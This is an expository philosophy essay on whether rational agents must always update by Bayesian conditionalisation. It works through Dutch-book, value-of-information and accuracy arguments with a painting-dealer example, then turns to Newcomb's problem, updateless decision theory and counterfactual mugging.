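# Is it always rational to update by Bayesian conditionalisation?

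## Degrees of belief, evidence and three senses of "updating"

Bayesian conditionalisation is a rule for revising degrees of belief in response to evidence. When an agent who follows it learns something, she adopts the degrees of belief that she previously held on the supposition that it was true. Most philosophers who describe belief with probabilities regard the rule as one of two core requirements on rational belief, the other being that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Counterfactual mugging, a gamble that *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Nesov (2009), poses a challenge to the rule. In this gamble, agents who update on what they see and then act on the result seem to do worse than agents who keep to the plan that looked best beforehand. Whether that is a reason to give up the rule depends a good deal on what "updating" means, and writers on the subject use the word in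 at least three senses.

### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the basic constraint on credences for a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. The credences in those possibilities should be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any broader claim should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where that claim holds. So an agent who gives each face of a die a credence of 1/6 should give "an even number" a credence of 1/2.

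Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* defines the conditional probability of B given A as the probability of both together divided by the probability of A, provided that the probability of A is not zero. For the die, the probability of a two given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Suppose a dealer thinks a painting is as likely to be genuine as forged. She can send it to a laboratory for a pigment test that gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case. Before the result arrives, she has credence 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 that the painting is genuine and passes, 0.1 that it is genuine and fails, 0.1 that it is forged and passes, and 0.4 that it is forged and fails.

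The painting passes, which rules out two of the four possibilities, so the dealer drops her credence in them to zero. The other two had credences of 0.4 and 0.1, so she doubles both to make them sum to 1. Her credence that the painting is genuine rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

In a simple case, conditionalisation just means dropping the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. The factor is the same because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a pass is equally true in both remaining possibilities, so it gives no reason to change their relative probabilities. The dealer thought one was four times as likely as the other before the pass, and she should still think so.

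Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here that is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.8. The theorem is useful because the quantities on the right are often easier to find than the one on the left. *Conditionalization*, an entry for a companion to epistemology, gives the example of a doctor who may know how reliable a test is and how common the disease is, and wants to know how likely it is that a patient who tests positive is ill. The result depends greatly on the starting credence. If only one in a hundred paintings of this kind had been genuine, the same pass from the same laboratory would have raised the dealer's credence from 0.01 to about 0.04.

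Bayes' theorem and the rule of conditionalisation have different standing. The theorem follows from the definition of conditional probability, and nobody in this debate disputes it, including critics of conditionalisation. It relates credences that an agent holds at a single time. Conditionalisation is a norm relating credences at two times. It requires the dealer's credence in "genuine" after she learns of the pass to equal her earlier credence in "genuine" *given a pass*. A dealer who reads the report, accepts that the painting passed, and stays at 0.5 has broken no law of probability, because her old credences were coherent and so are her new ones. If she has violated anything, it is a requirement on how the old and new credences should fit together.

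The dealer's credences before the report are her *prior*, and her credences after it are her *posterior*. The things she might learn, a pass or a fail, form an *evidence partition*, a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. The rule also assumes that the evidence is everything she learned. If she hears both that the painting passed and that the technician was drunk, she has to conditionalise on both.

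Conditionalisation does not settle what the prior should have been. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, for instance that an agent spread her credence evenly over certain possibilities when she has no reason to favour one. The choice of prior matters more for someone who plans to keep *acting* on it after the evidence is in than for someone who conditionalises, since conditionalising gradually reduces the prior's influence as evidence accumulates.

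### Acts, plans and the two points of view

Credences guide action through expected utility. A utility is a number measuring how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that costs 40p and pays £1 on heads. The bettor is equally likely to gain 60p or lose 40p, so the bet has an expected value of 10p, and an agent who cares only about money and values each penny equally should take it.

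Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the general formula as

EU(a) = the sum, over all possibilities w, of cr(w : a) × u(w),

where u(w) is the utility of w and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for how likely w is if the agent performs act a. Decision theorists disagree about how to fill in the placeholder. In the dealer's case the disagreement makes no difference, because whether she buys the painting has no bearing of any kind on who painted it.

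Suppose buying it would gain her $1,000 if it is genuine and lose her $1,000 if it is forged, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. Not buying it has a utility of zero either way. With her prior of 0.5, buying also has an expected utility of zero. After a pass, the expected utility of buying is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600, and after a fail it is −600.

Buying is an *act*. A *plan* is a function that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls such a function a policy. In the dealer's decision tree, the root is the point where she is waiting for the report. Two branches lead from it, one for a pass and one for a fail, each with a probability of 0.5. Each branch ends at a choice point, where she either buys or leaves. With two observations and two acts, there are four plans.

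| Plan | After a pass | After a fail | Expected utility at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only after a pass | buy | leave | 300 |
| Always buy | buy | buy | 0 |
| Never buy | leave | leave | 0 |
| Buy only after a fail | leave | buy | −300 |

To judge *ex ante* is to compare whole plans at the root, using the prior. To judge *ex post* is to compare the acts available at one of the two choice points, using the posterior after receiving the report. The agent need not ever have been at the root for the ex ante view to apply. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe that view in terms of what she would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time before she found herself in the problem.

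For the dealer the two views agree. Ex ante, the best plan is to buy only after a pass, and when the pass arrives, buying is also the best act ex post. This agreement does not depend on the particular numbers. The value of a plan at the root is the probability of a pass times the value of what she does after a pass, plus the probability of a fail times the value of what she does after a fail. Changing her act on one branch does not affect the other term, so she can find the best plan by finding the best act on each branch separately, which is what she would do if she waited for the report and then chose. A decision problem is *separable* when the payoff after one observation does not depend on what the agent would do after another.

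The two views can differ for reasons unrelated to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses, who would most like to sail freely past the sirens, hear them, and continue home to Ithaca. He can foresee that once he hears the song he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. This is an instance of *binding*, or committing oneself irrevocably in advance to a later act. Some decision theorists instead defend resolute choice, the view that an agent in suitable circumstances should stick, at every choice point, to the strategy she first judged best. *Decision Theory* raises the worry that an agent who follows an earlier plan against what she now prefers, all things considered, seems to defy the notion of a preference.

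The song changes what Ulysses wants, so he has reason to think his later self's judgement has gone wrong. Cases are harder when the agent wants the same thing throughout and has only learned something true.

### Newcomb's problem

Those cases usually involve a *predictor*, a being or mechanism (often called Omega) that forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. The standard introduction to predictors is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who devised it. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. She knows all of this.

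Evidential decision theorists fill in Meacham's placeholder with the agent's credence in each possibility conditional on her performing the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news. If the agent trusts the predictor to be right 95% of the time, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the value of taking only the opaque box at 950,000 and the value of taking both at 51,000 (in pounds), so an evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about, not what it merely indicates. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it holds, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

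Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreement, but the question about conditionalisation does not depend on the answer. The agent makes no informative observation between learning the rules and choosing, so she has nothing to update on. The problem matters here because of how it looks ex ante. Cooper and colleagues take one-boxing to be the ex ante optimal policy. Even if the predictor is only 75% accurate, the policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $251,000. They add that their notion of ex ante optimality is evidential, and that for a causal decision theorist the verdict can depend on where the root of the tree lies. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, then from any standpoint after her birth she cannot influence the forecast, and a causal decision theorist will still favour taking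 both.

### Three things that "updating" can mean

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can see their contents before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box *upon seeing it full*. Suppose she sees the million. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, as before. An evidential decision theorist now takes both as well, because she can already see what the box contains and her choice is no longer evidence about it.

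However, agents of either sort rarely see the million. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they win $11,000 on average. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that the agents' expected winnings would rise to $990,010 if they could bind themselves beforehand to taking one box whenever the second box is full, and both sorts of agent would gladly do so. The problem is not separable, because what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects how likely she is to see an empty one.

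An agent might carry out the plan that is best ex ante even though nothing binds her to it. She takes only the box if she sees that it is full, and takes the thousand if she sees that the box is empty. Whether she updates depends on which of three senses of "updating" is meant.

It might be about *revising her credences*. She can do this like anybody else. Before looking, she was nearly sure that the second box would be full, given her plan and the predictor's record. Now she sees the money and is certain. She also knows that she can take another $1,000 from the other box.

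It might be about *responding to what she observes*, that is, letting her act depend on it. She does this too, leaving the thousand when the second box is full and taking it when the box is empty, as her plan prescribes.

Or the question might be whether she *chooses by the posterior*, ranking the acts now open to her by their expected utility under her revised credences. She does not, because she takes one box even though, by those credences, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. She instead *chooses by the prior*, performing whatever act belongs to the plan that had the highest expected utility before the observation.

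The three can also occur separately in more ordinary cases. A dealer who has already signed a contract to buy the painting, and then hears that it failed, revises her credence down to 0.2 and buys it anyway. Her clerk, sent to the auction with the instruction "buy if the laboratory reports a pass", responds to the report while having no opinion about who painted the picture. The separation is not complete, because the clerk must at least notice what the report says, which is already a small change of belief. Choosing by the posterior also requires revision, since nobody can choose by a posterior that she has not formed. More importantly, the converse is false, because an agent can conditionalise flawlessly and still decline to rank her acts by the result.

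An agent who chooses by the prior often behaves exactly like one who chooses by the posterior. In the dealer's original problem, the first agent picks the plan "buy only after a pass", sees a pass, and buys, as the second would. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* goes further, claiming that an agent who selects policies can always act as if she were conditioning on everything she observes, but that an agent who conditions on her observations cannot always act as if she were selecting policies. Doing whatever the posterior favours is itself a policy, so the policy-selector will adopt it if it is the best one available.

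MacDermott and colleagues show that, to act as she would have bound herself to act, the agent must choose among plans instead of acts *and* leave her observation out of the calculation. Suppose she sees the full box first and then compares complete plans using her posterior. She is now certain that the box is full, so every plan is worth whatever she would get by following its instructions for a full box, and the plans that prescribe taking both boxes come out $1,000 ahead. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision theory "updateless" if it has both features and "updateful" if the agent chooses an act and conditions on what she has observed. Causal and evidential decision theory each have an updateless version, and both of these versions take one box when the boxes are transparent.

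Their definition concerns only the calculation of expected utility, so it leaves open whether an updateless agent revises her credences. The label can give the impression that she does not, and some of the proposals they group together are about not performing a Bayesian update on one's *beliefs* after an observation. They regard this as almost the same idea as selecting the best policy, and they may well be right if the aim is to predict what an agent will do. But the difference is large if the question is whether rationality requires conditionalisation, which is a rule about credences. An agent who sees the million, becomes certain that it is there, and leaves the thousand on the table has not obviously broken that rule.

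Whether updating is always rationally required may depend on which sense of "updating" is meant. A person could consistently hold that credences should always follow the evidence but that choices should sometimes not follow the credences. A separate question is what to conclude if updating fails somewhere. A single bad result might be a reason to abandon the rule everywhere, to restrict it to separable problems, or to keep it as a rule for belief and blame the step from belief to action.

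## The arguments that a rational agent must conditionalise

The dealer who stays at 0.5 after a pass is coherent, so an argument against her has to show that she loses something by staying there. *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) groups four arguments meant to show this. Two appeal to practical benefits such as money, and two to the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. There are other arguments for conditionalisation, from symmetry for instance, but these four bear most directly on counterfactual mugging, because they too depend on how well the agent does under different ways of updating.

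### Three versions of the rule

Pettigrew distinguishes three norms called conditionalisation. *Actual conditionalisation* requires an agent who learns E to adopt her prior credences given E. *Plan conditionalisation* requires that the updating plan she endorses before the evidence arrives prescribe this response to each thing she might learn. *Dispositional conditionalisation* requires her to be disposed to respond this way, whether or not she has thought about it.

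An agent can satisfy one of these and violate another. The dealer might sincerely plan to move to 0.8 after a pass and then, in her excitement, move to 0.95. People also have dispositions that they would not endorse. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen (1996) imagines that hearing a friend was trying to give up smoking would move him emotionally and make him confident that the friend would succeed. But he might have no inclination today to bet at long odds that the friend would succeed.

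All four arguments primarily concern plans or dispositions. They all assume that the agent learns some proposition with certainty, that this proposition comes from an evidence partition, and that she already had an opinion about every cell of the partition. Philosophers disagree about how often all three assumptions hold, but Pettigrew thinks they can agree that this sometimes happens, for example when someone steps on digital scales or asks an expert a yes-or-no question. The assumptions also hold for the dealer's laboratory report if she is sure to read it correctly.

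### The Dutch strategy argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for the person who accepts them, whatever happens. David Lewis devised a version in which the bets are offered at different times, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. The premises below are close to those in Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, with the assumption about betting made explicit.

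1. An agent with credence p in a claim regards p dollars as a fair price, for buying or for selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.
2. Suppose she will learn which cell of a partition is true. If she plans any response other than conditionalising, a bookmaker who knows her plan, and otherwise knows no more than she does, can arrange bets that she will regard as fair when he offers them and that together are sure to lose her money. If she plans to conditionalise, he cannot.
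3. A rational agent has a plan that settles on one set of new credences for each thing she might learn.
4. A rational agent is not open to a loss of this kind.
5. So a rational agent plans to conditionalise.

The second premise is a theorem, which the dealer's case illustrates. Her credence that the painting will pass is 0.5, and her credence that it is genuine given a pass is 0.8, but suppose she plans to adopt a credence of only 0.6 that it is genuine if it passes. Before the report arrives, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if the painting is genuine, with a refund if it fails the test. He also sells her a side bet for $0.10 that pays $0.20 if the painting passes. Both prices are fair by her prior. If the painting passes, he buys back the $1 ticket for $0.60, which is then her fair price.

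| | Passes, genuine | Passes, forged | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket at $0.80, refunded after a fail | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Side bet on a pass | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Resale of the ticket at $0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | no sale |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives the general method. The sure loss equals the gap between the planned posterior and the one that conditionalising requires, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Here the loss is 0.2 × 0.5, or $0.10. Without the side bet, the dealer would lose $0.20 after a pass and nothing after a fail; the side bet spreads the loss over both cases. If she had planned to move her probability too far rather than too little, the bookmaker would have taken the opposite side of each bet.

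The bookmaker cannot do this to a dealer who plans to conditionalise. She will trade at $0.80 after a pass, which is already her fair price for the refundable ticket. Any later bet with her therefore has an equivalent that she would accept today, so the bookmaker gains nothing by waiting. Bruno de Finetti had proved that bets made at a single time cannot guarantee a loss for someone whose prices obey the laws of probability.

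It matters that the bookmaker can plan the loss in advance, because even a rational agent can end up with a certain loss. Gallow describes a rational agent who buys a $1 ticket on some claim for $0.60, then receives evidence against the claim and buys a $1 ticket on its negation, also for $0.60. She is now certain to lose $0.20. But nobody could have planned this loss, because the evidence might have supported the claim, and then she would not have bought the second ticket.

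Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, objects that an agent in the dealer's position will foresee the loss. She knows that she would sell for $0.60 after a pass, so accepting today's bets means losing $0.10, and she refuses them. Skyrms replies that Maher has assumed, without good reason, that the bookmaker then leaves. If he returns after a pass anyway, the dealer will sell him for $0.60 a $1 ticket that she now values at $0.80 conditional on a pass. Refusing today's bets therefore has an expected cost of 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10, the same as accepting them. If the bookmaker also pays a small premium on every transaction, she will prefer to accept, since she then collects more premiums. His threat to return is credible, because a bookmaker who shared her prior and conditionalised would expect to profit by it.

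Even on this reply, the dealer faces only an expected loss after a refusal, since a fail would cost her nothing. Skyrms also agrees with Maher that the theorem does not show that everyone must have an updating rule, or that rationality requires avoiding a sure loss no matter what.

There is also some reason to doubt that a planned loss always reveals irrationality. Maher considers someone who is sure that she cannot drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that she would then think she could. A bookmaker can exploit the difference between her present and future opinions much as he exploits the dealer, yet she is right to distrust her drunken self. Briggs (2009) defends the argument for conditionalisation in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, answering that betting losses reveal incoherence in someone who plans not to conditionalise, but self-doubt, a less serious defect, in the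 drinker.

Christensen locates the incoherence in the agent's beliefs before the evidence arrives. He sets the later bet aside because beliefs held at different times need not agree. If the dealer endorses 0.6 as the reasonable credence to have after a pass, she should already regard $0.60 as a fair price at which to sell the refundable ticket. But she also regards $0.80 as a fair price at which to buy it, so she values the same bet at two prices at once, and the bookmaker can exploit her before the report arrives. On this reading, the loss is only a symptom of her inconsistent valuations, and it doesn't matter whether any such bookmaker exists. However, the argument applies only to an agent who endorses her plan as the reasonable response to the evidence. If she is merely disposed to move to 0.6, or adopted the plan without thinking it reasonable, she has no reason to sell at $0.60 today.

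Howson, whose argument Maher discusses, tries to justify conditionalisation without appealing to a sure loss. He reads the probability of H given E as the betting odds on H that would be fair if the agent learned E and nothing else. When she learns only E, it seems to follow that those odds are now fair. Maher replies that this doesn't follow, because someone who accepts "if A, then B" and then learns A can stay consistent by giving up the conditional instead of accepting B.

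Pettigrew criticises the third premise, that a plan allows only one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose the dealer's plan permits her to move to either 0.6 or 0.9 after a pass, and she thinks 0.9 is twice as likely. The weighted average is 0.8. A bookmaker who sells her the ticket at $0.80 can no longer be sure of buying it back for less, and Pettigrew proves that no betting strategy is sure to beat an agent of this kind. Almost any posterior belongs to some permissive plan that is safe in the same way. Without the third premise, the argument therefore shows little more about the dealer's actual response than that she must be certain of the pass. Pettigrew thinks the premise fits poorly with subjective Bayesianism, which is so permissive about priors.

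### The value of free information

The next argument, which doesn't involve a bookmaker, grew out of a result about whether to look at evidence before acting. Leonard Savage in 1954 and I. J. Good in 1967 each proved that free information never has negative expected utility for an agent who conditionalises. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain.

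Suppose someone offers the dealer a bet that pays her 10 if the painting is genuine and costs her 12 if it is forged. With her prior of 0.5, accepting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so she would decline and get nothing. Now suppose she can see the laboratory's report first, for free. After a pass, accepting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so she accepts. After a fail, it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 12 = −7.6, so she declines. Each result has a probability of 0.5, so the offer is worth 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.8 to her with the report. Without the report it is worth 0, so the report is worth 2.8 to her.

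The general proof compares two ways of choosing:

sum over E of P(E) × [max over a of EU(a given E)] ≥ max over a of [sum over E of P(E) × EU(a given E)].

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks one act for all of them, as she must if she chooses without looking. She could also pick the same act every time on the left, so looking cannot lower her expected utility. Looking raises it whenever no single act is best after every result she might see.

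Good assumed conditionalisation and concluded that evidence is worth having. In 1976, Peter Brown instead compared different ways of updating. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) set out his reasoning in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. The agent will face a choice once the evidence is in, and will take the option with the highest expected utility under her new credences. The value of an updating plan in a given state of the world is the utility of the option it would lead her to take in that state. She should adopt the plan with the highest expected value under her prior. Brown proved that no plan has a higher expected value than conditionalising in any such choice, and that for every rival plan there is some choice in which conditionalising has a higher expected value. So she should plan to conditionalise.

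*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the main steps of the proof. Let a* be the option that is best by the conditionalised posterior after E. Then for any other option a,

sum over states w in E of P(w) × U(a*, w) ≥ sum over states w in E of P(w) × U(a, w).

Dividing both sides by P(E) turns them into expected utilities under the posterior, and a* has the highest by definition. Adding the inequalities for every cell of the partition gives the result.

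"Strictly better in some choice" can be a weak advantage. A dealer who plans to move to a probability of 0.6 after a pass would still accept the bet that pays 10 or costs 12, since at 0.6 it is worth 1.2, so her mistake costs her nothing. If the possible loss were 20, she would decline the bet at 0.6, even though it is worth 4 by her prior probabilities given a pass. Her expected loss beforehand from declining is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

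Brown's argument assumes that credences affect the agent's utility only through the choices they lead to. Maher imagines a superior being who grants eternal bliss to all and only those who are certain that pigs can fly, and a drug that produces this certainty. Taking the drug is rational but violates conditionalisation. Christensen doubts that such a case counts against conditionalisation as a norm for belief, because it seems possible to construct the same kind of case against modus ponens. His doubt seems right, since someone who takes the drug has an excellent reason to become certain that pigs can fly but no evidence that they can.

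Maher's second case involves no reward for believing anything. An agent can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a certain man knows how the coin will land, but knows that if she talks to him she will become certain of what he says. Talking to him is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and not talking is worth nothing, so she should talk to him even though she will become overconfident. This does not contradict Brown's theorem, because she would make the same bet if she stopped at 90% confidence, but she cannot stop there. Maher concludes that conditionalisation is required only when other things are equal.

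Good's result also has exceptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's presuppositions. One condition Maher lists is that the agent still has the same acts available after gathering the evidence. If a seller withdraws his offer from anyone who has read a certain report, a buyer may do better not to read it.

Plans that permit several responses cause trouble here too, because it is not obvious how to value them. Pettigrew considers averaging over the permitted responses, and conditionalising then still comes out best. The alternative is to count the agent's own response as part of the state of the world. A dealer whose plan permits a credence of 0.6 or 0.9 might think the painting more likely to be genuine if she finds herself at 0.9. She is then in effect conditionalising on both the pass and her reaction to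 it, and by that standard her plan is as good as any. Pettigrew knows of no argument that rules out this way of valuing plans, and the same difficulty affects both arguments from accuracy.

### Expected accuracy

Someone could accept Brown's argument as advice about making money and still wonder what it has to do with belief. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) address this by replacing practical utility with epistemic value. In the version that Pettigrew and Briggs discuss, that value is accuracy, or closeness to the truth.

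A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. A credence of 0.8 in a true claim scores 0.04, and the same credence in a false claim scores 0.64. An agent's total score is the sum of the scores for each of her credences. The argument requires a measure that is *strictly proper*, meaning that an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability always expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. It also requires her to choose the updating plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy, as judged by her prior. Greaves and Wallace prove that she must then choose the conditionalising plan, leaving aside evidence to which she gave zero credence.

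In the dealer's case, consider only her credence x in "genuine" after a pass. Given a pass, her prior makes its expected Brier score

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x².

This is 0.16 when x is 0.8, 0.20 when x is 0.6, and 0.25 when x stays at 0.5. The minimum is at 0.8.

The argument depends on the choice of inaccuracy measure. If inaccuracy were the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.8 × (1 − x) + 0.2 × x, which is lowest when x is 1. The dealer would then do best to become certain that the painting is genuine because of a test that is wrong one time in five. The requirement of strict propriety excludes this measure, so anyone who rejects that requirement can resist the argument.

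Pettigrew and Briggs worry instead about the authority of the prior. If the prior is special because the evidence uniquely supports it, then the argument applies only to agents with such priors. If it is special because it is the agent's own, then failing to conditionalise is unwise by her own standards but not inconsistent, much as buying a lottery ticket is a bad bet that sometimes wins. Decision theorists who allow more risk aversion than expected utility theory permits may also deny that she should minimise *expected* inaccuracy.

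### Accuracy dominance

Pettigrew and Briggs's own argument avoids both problems by not taking any prior for granted. They assess a prior and an updating plan as a pair. The pair's inaccuracy in a given state is the inaccuracy of the prior plus the inaccuracy of the posterior the plan prescribes in that state. One pair dominates another if it is less inaccurate in every state. They assume that a rational agent avoids any pair that is dominated by an undominated pair. They prove that, if the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper and meets some technical conditions, every pair that violates conditionalisation is dominated by a pair that satisfies both conditionalisation and the laws of probability, and no pair that satisfies both is dominated.

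The dealer who plans to move to 0.6 is an example. In a simplified version of her case, there are only three possibilities: a pass with a genuine painting, a pass with a forgery, and a fail. Her prior credences in them are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. A rival has priors of 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49 and conditionalises, so moves to 2/3 after a pass. Both would be certain of a fail if it happened. Their total Brier scores, before and after the report, are as follows.

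| | Passes, genuine | Passes, forged | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.4, 0.1, 0.5; moves to 0.6 after a pass | 0.940 | 1.940 | 0.420 |
| Prior 0.34, 0.17, 0.49; moves to 2/3 after a pass | 0.927 | 1.933 | 0.405 |

The rival is more accurate whatever happens, but she has a different prior. If the dealer had kept her own prior and conditionalised, moving to 0.8, her score in the case of a pass and a forgery would have been 2.5, which is worse than the 1.94 she gets by moving to 0.6. So the argument counts against the combination of her prior and her plan, but leaves open which of them she should change. Pettigrew and Briggs accept that they have established what they call a *wide-scope* norm, which forbids a combination, and not a *narrow-scope* one, which would require an agent with a particular prior to conditionalise on it.

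A sceptic can also question whether accuracy at different times should be added together. The dealer's total accuracy over the two times is lower than her rival's, but someone who thinks that only accuracy at each time matters will not see this as a flaw. Pettigrew and Briggs reply that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime, but they admit they are unsure how to settle the dispute.

### From the plan to the later belief

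Even if these arguments succeed, they establish only what the dealer should plan before she reads the report. According to Pettigrew, the usual way to conclude what she should believe afterwards is to assume that agents always know which partition their evidence will come from, that they must plan a response to each cell, and that they must then carry out the plan. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions, and Pettigrew has denied the last.

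Pettigrew and Briggs give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes her mind in the afternoon, and sells them to a friend for slightly less than she paid. She would have been better off never buying them, but selling them is not irrational, since she has changed her mind. Pettigrew and Briggs think that a believer may change her mind as well. Once the report arrives, it is not obvious why she should still defer to her old prior, since that prior does not take the report into account.

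In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew defends an argument that applies once the agent has her evidence. She weights each state by her prior, but counts accuracy only in the states that her evidence leaves open. After a pass, the dealer would minimise 0.4 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x², which again gives 0.8 but requires no earlier plan. Dmitri Gallow had objected that the weights no longer sum to 1, so the standard defences of maximising expected utility do not apply. He had also objected that the argument gives someone who cares only about accuracy no reason to ignore the states that the evidence excludes. Pettigrew answers the second objection by saying that such a person cares how accurate her credences *actually* are, and she now knows that the excluded states are not actual.

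### Payoffs on the other branch

All four arguments assume separability, which means that nothing the agent would do or believe after one observation affects her payoff after another. These disputes are not about this assumption, but it is the one that matters most for counterfactual mugging. Brown values a plan in each state by the option the agent would take in that state, and Greaves and Wallace score it by the credences she would have there. Pettigrew and Briggs add only the score of the prior. The bookmaker knows the dealer's whole plan, but after a fail he charges her nothing for what she would have sold him after a pass. Without separability, Brown could not consider one cell at a time and then add up the results.

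Suppose the person offering the bet that pays 10 or costs 12 can predict what the dealer would do. After a fail, he charges her 6 if she would have accepted the bet after a pass. A dealer who conditionalises and chooses by the posterior will accept after a pass, because the bet is still worth 5.6 to her at that point. Before the report, her expected utility is 0.5 × 5.6 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.2. A dealer who planned to ignore the report and stay at 0.5 would decline the bet in either case and break even. So if both dealers will act on whatever credences they end up with, the plan that violates conditionalisation has the higher expected utility, calculated from the prior.

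## Counterfactual mugging, the gamble in which updating seems to lose

In the dealer's last bet, the other party charged her after a fail for what she would have done after a pass. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, with a coin toss in place of the laboratory report. Nesov (2009) introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a short post on the forum LessWrong.

Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. Omega predicts such choices reliably and never lies. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so she could not commit in advance, and she will never meet Omega again. She has to decide whether to pay.

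### The two calculations

She has nothing to decide after heads, so there are only two plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once she knows it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin toss, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. After the agent conditionalises on "tails", her credence in heads drops from 0.5 to 0. By her lights, she now has no chance of getting the $10,000, so paying would only lose her $100. Her desires have not changed, as Ulysses's do, and what she has learned is true.

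If Omega had asked her before announcing the result, she would have agreed to pay on tails, for an expected gain of $4,950. If she hears the result first and chooses by the posterior, she loses that whole expected gain. So a free and accurate announcement can have negative expected utility for an agent who conditionalises. Good's theorem rules this out only for separable problems.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Let p be the probability that it forecasts correctly, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. If p is less than 1, a refuser has some chance of winning the prize because Omega may mistake them for a payer.

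Pay: 0.5 × p × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000p − 50

Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − p) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000p

Paying is the better plan when 10,000p > 5,050, or p > 0.505, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, paying has an expected value of $4,450, compared with $500 for refusing.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, states the condition in a way that also covers predictors who are better at spotting one kind of agent than the other. Paying must make a forecast of "pays" more likely by a large enough margin. With these stakes, the required margin is one percentage point, because 0.5 × $10,000 × 0.01 equals the expected cost of $50. With a prize of $1,000 it would be ten points, and with a prize of $100 no predictor would be good enough. These figures apply to an agent who values money in proportion to its amount. Someone who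 needs her last $100 for food might reasonably plan to refuse.

The case for paying has to rest on the average over both results, since the regret that a refuser would feel after heads arises just as easily in a bad gamble. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined that the coin had landed heads and that Omega was telling the agent she had missed $10,000 because she would have refused to pay. She would certainly wish she had been the sort of person who pays. Another commenter swapped the amounts, so that Omega withholds $100 from anyone who would have refused to hand over $10,000. After heads, she would again wish she had been a payer, but the plan to pay now has an expected value of −$4,950.

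### What the stipulations exclude

People often pay for lost gambles they never agreed to. One commenter described a company that sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and comes to your street with only two left, one of which is the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys a ticket on your behalf. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Several readers thought you owe him the money, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it.

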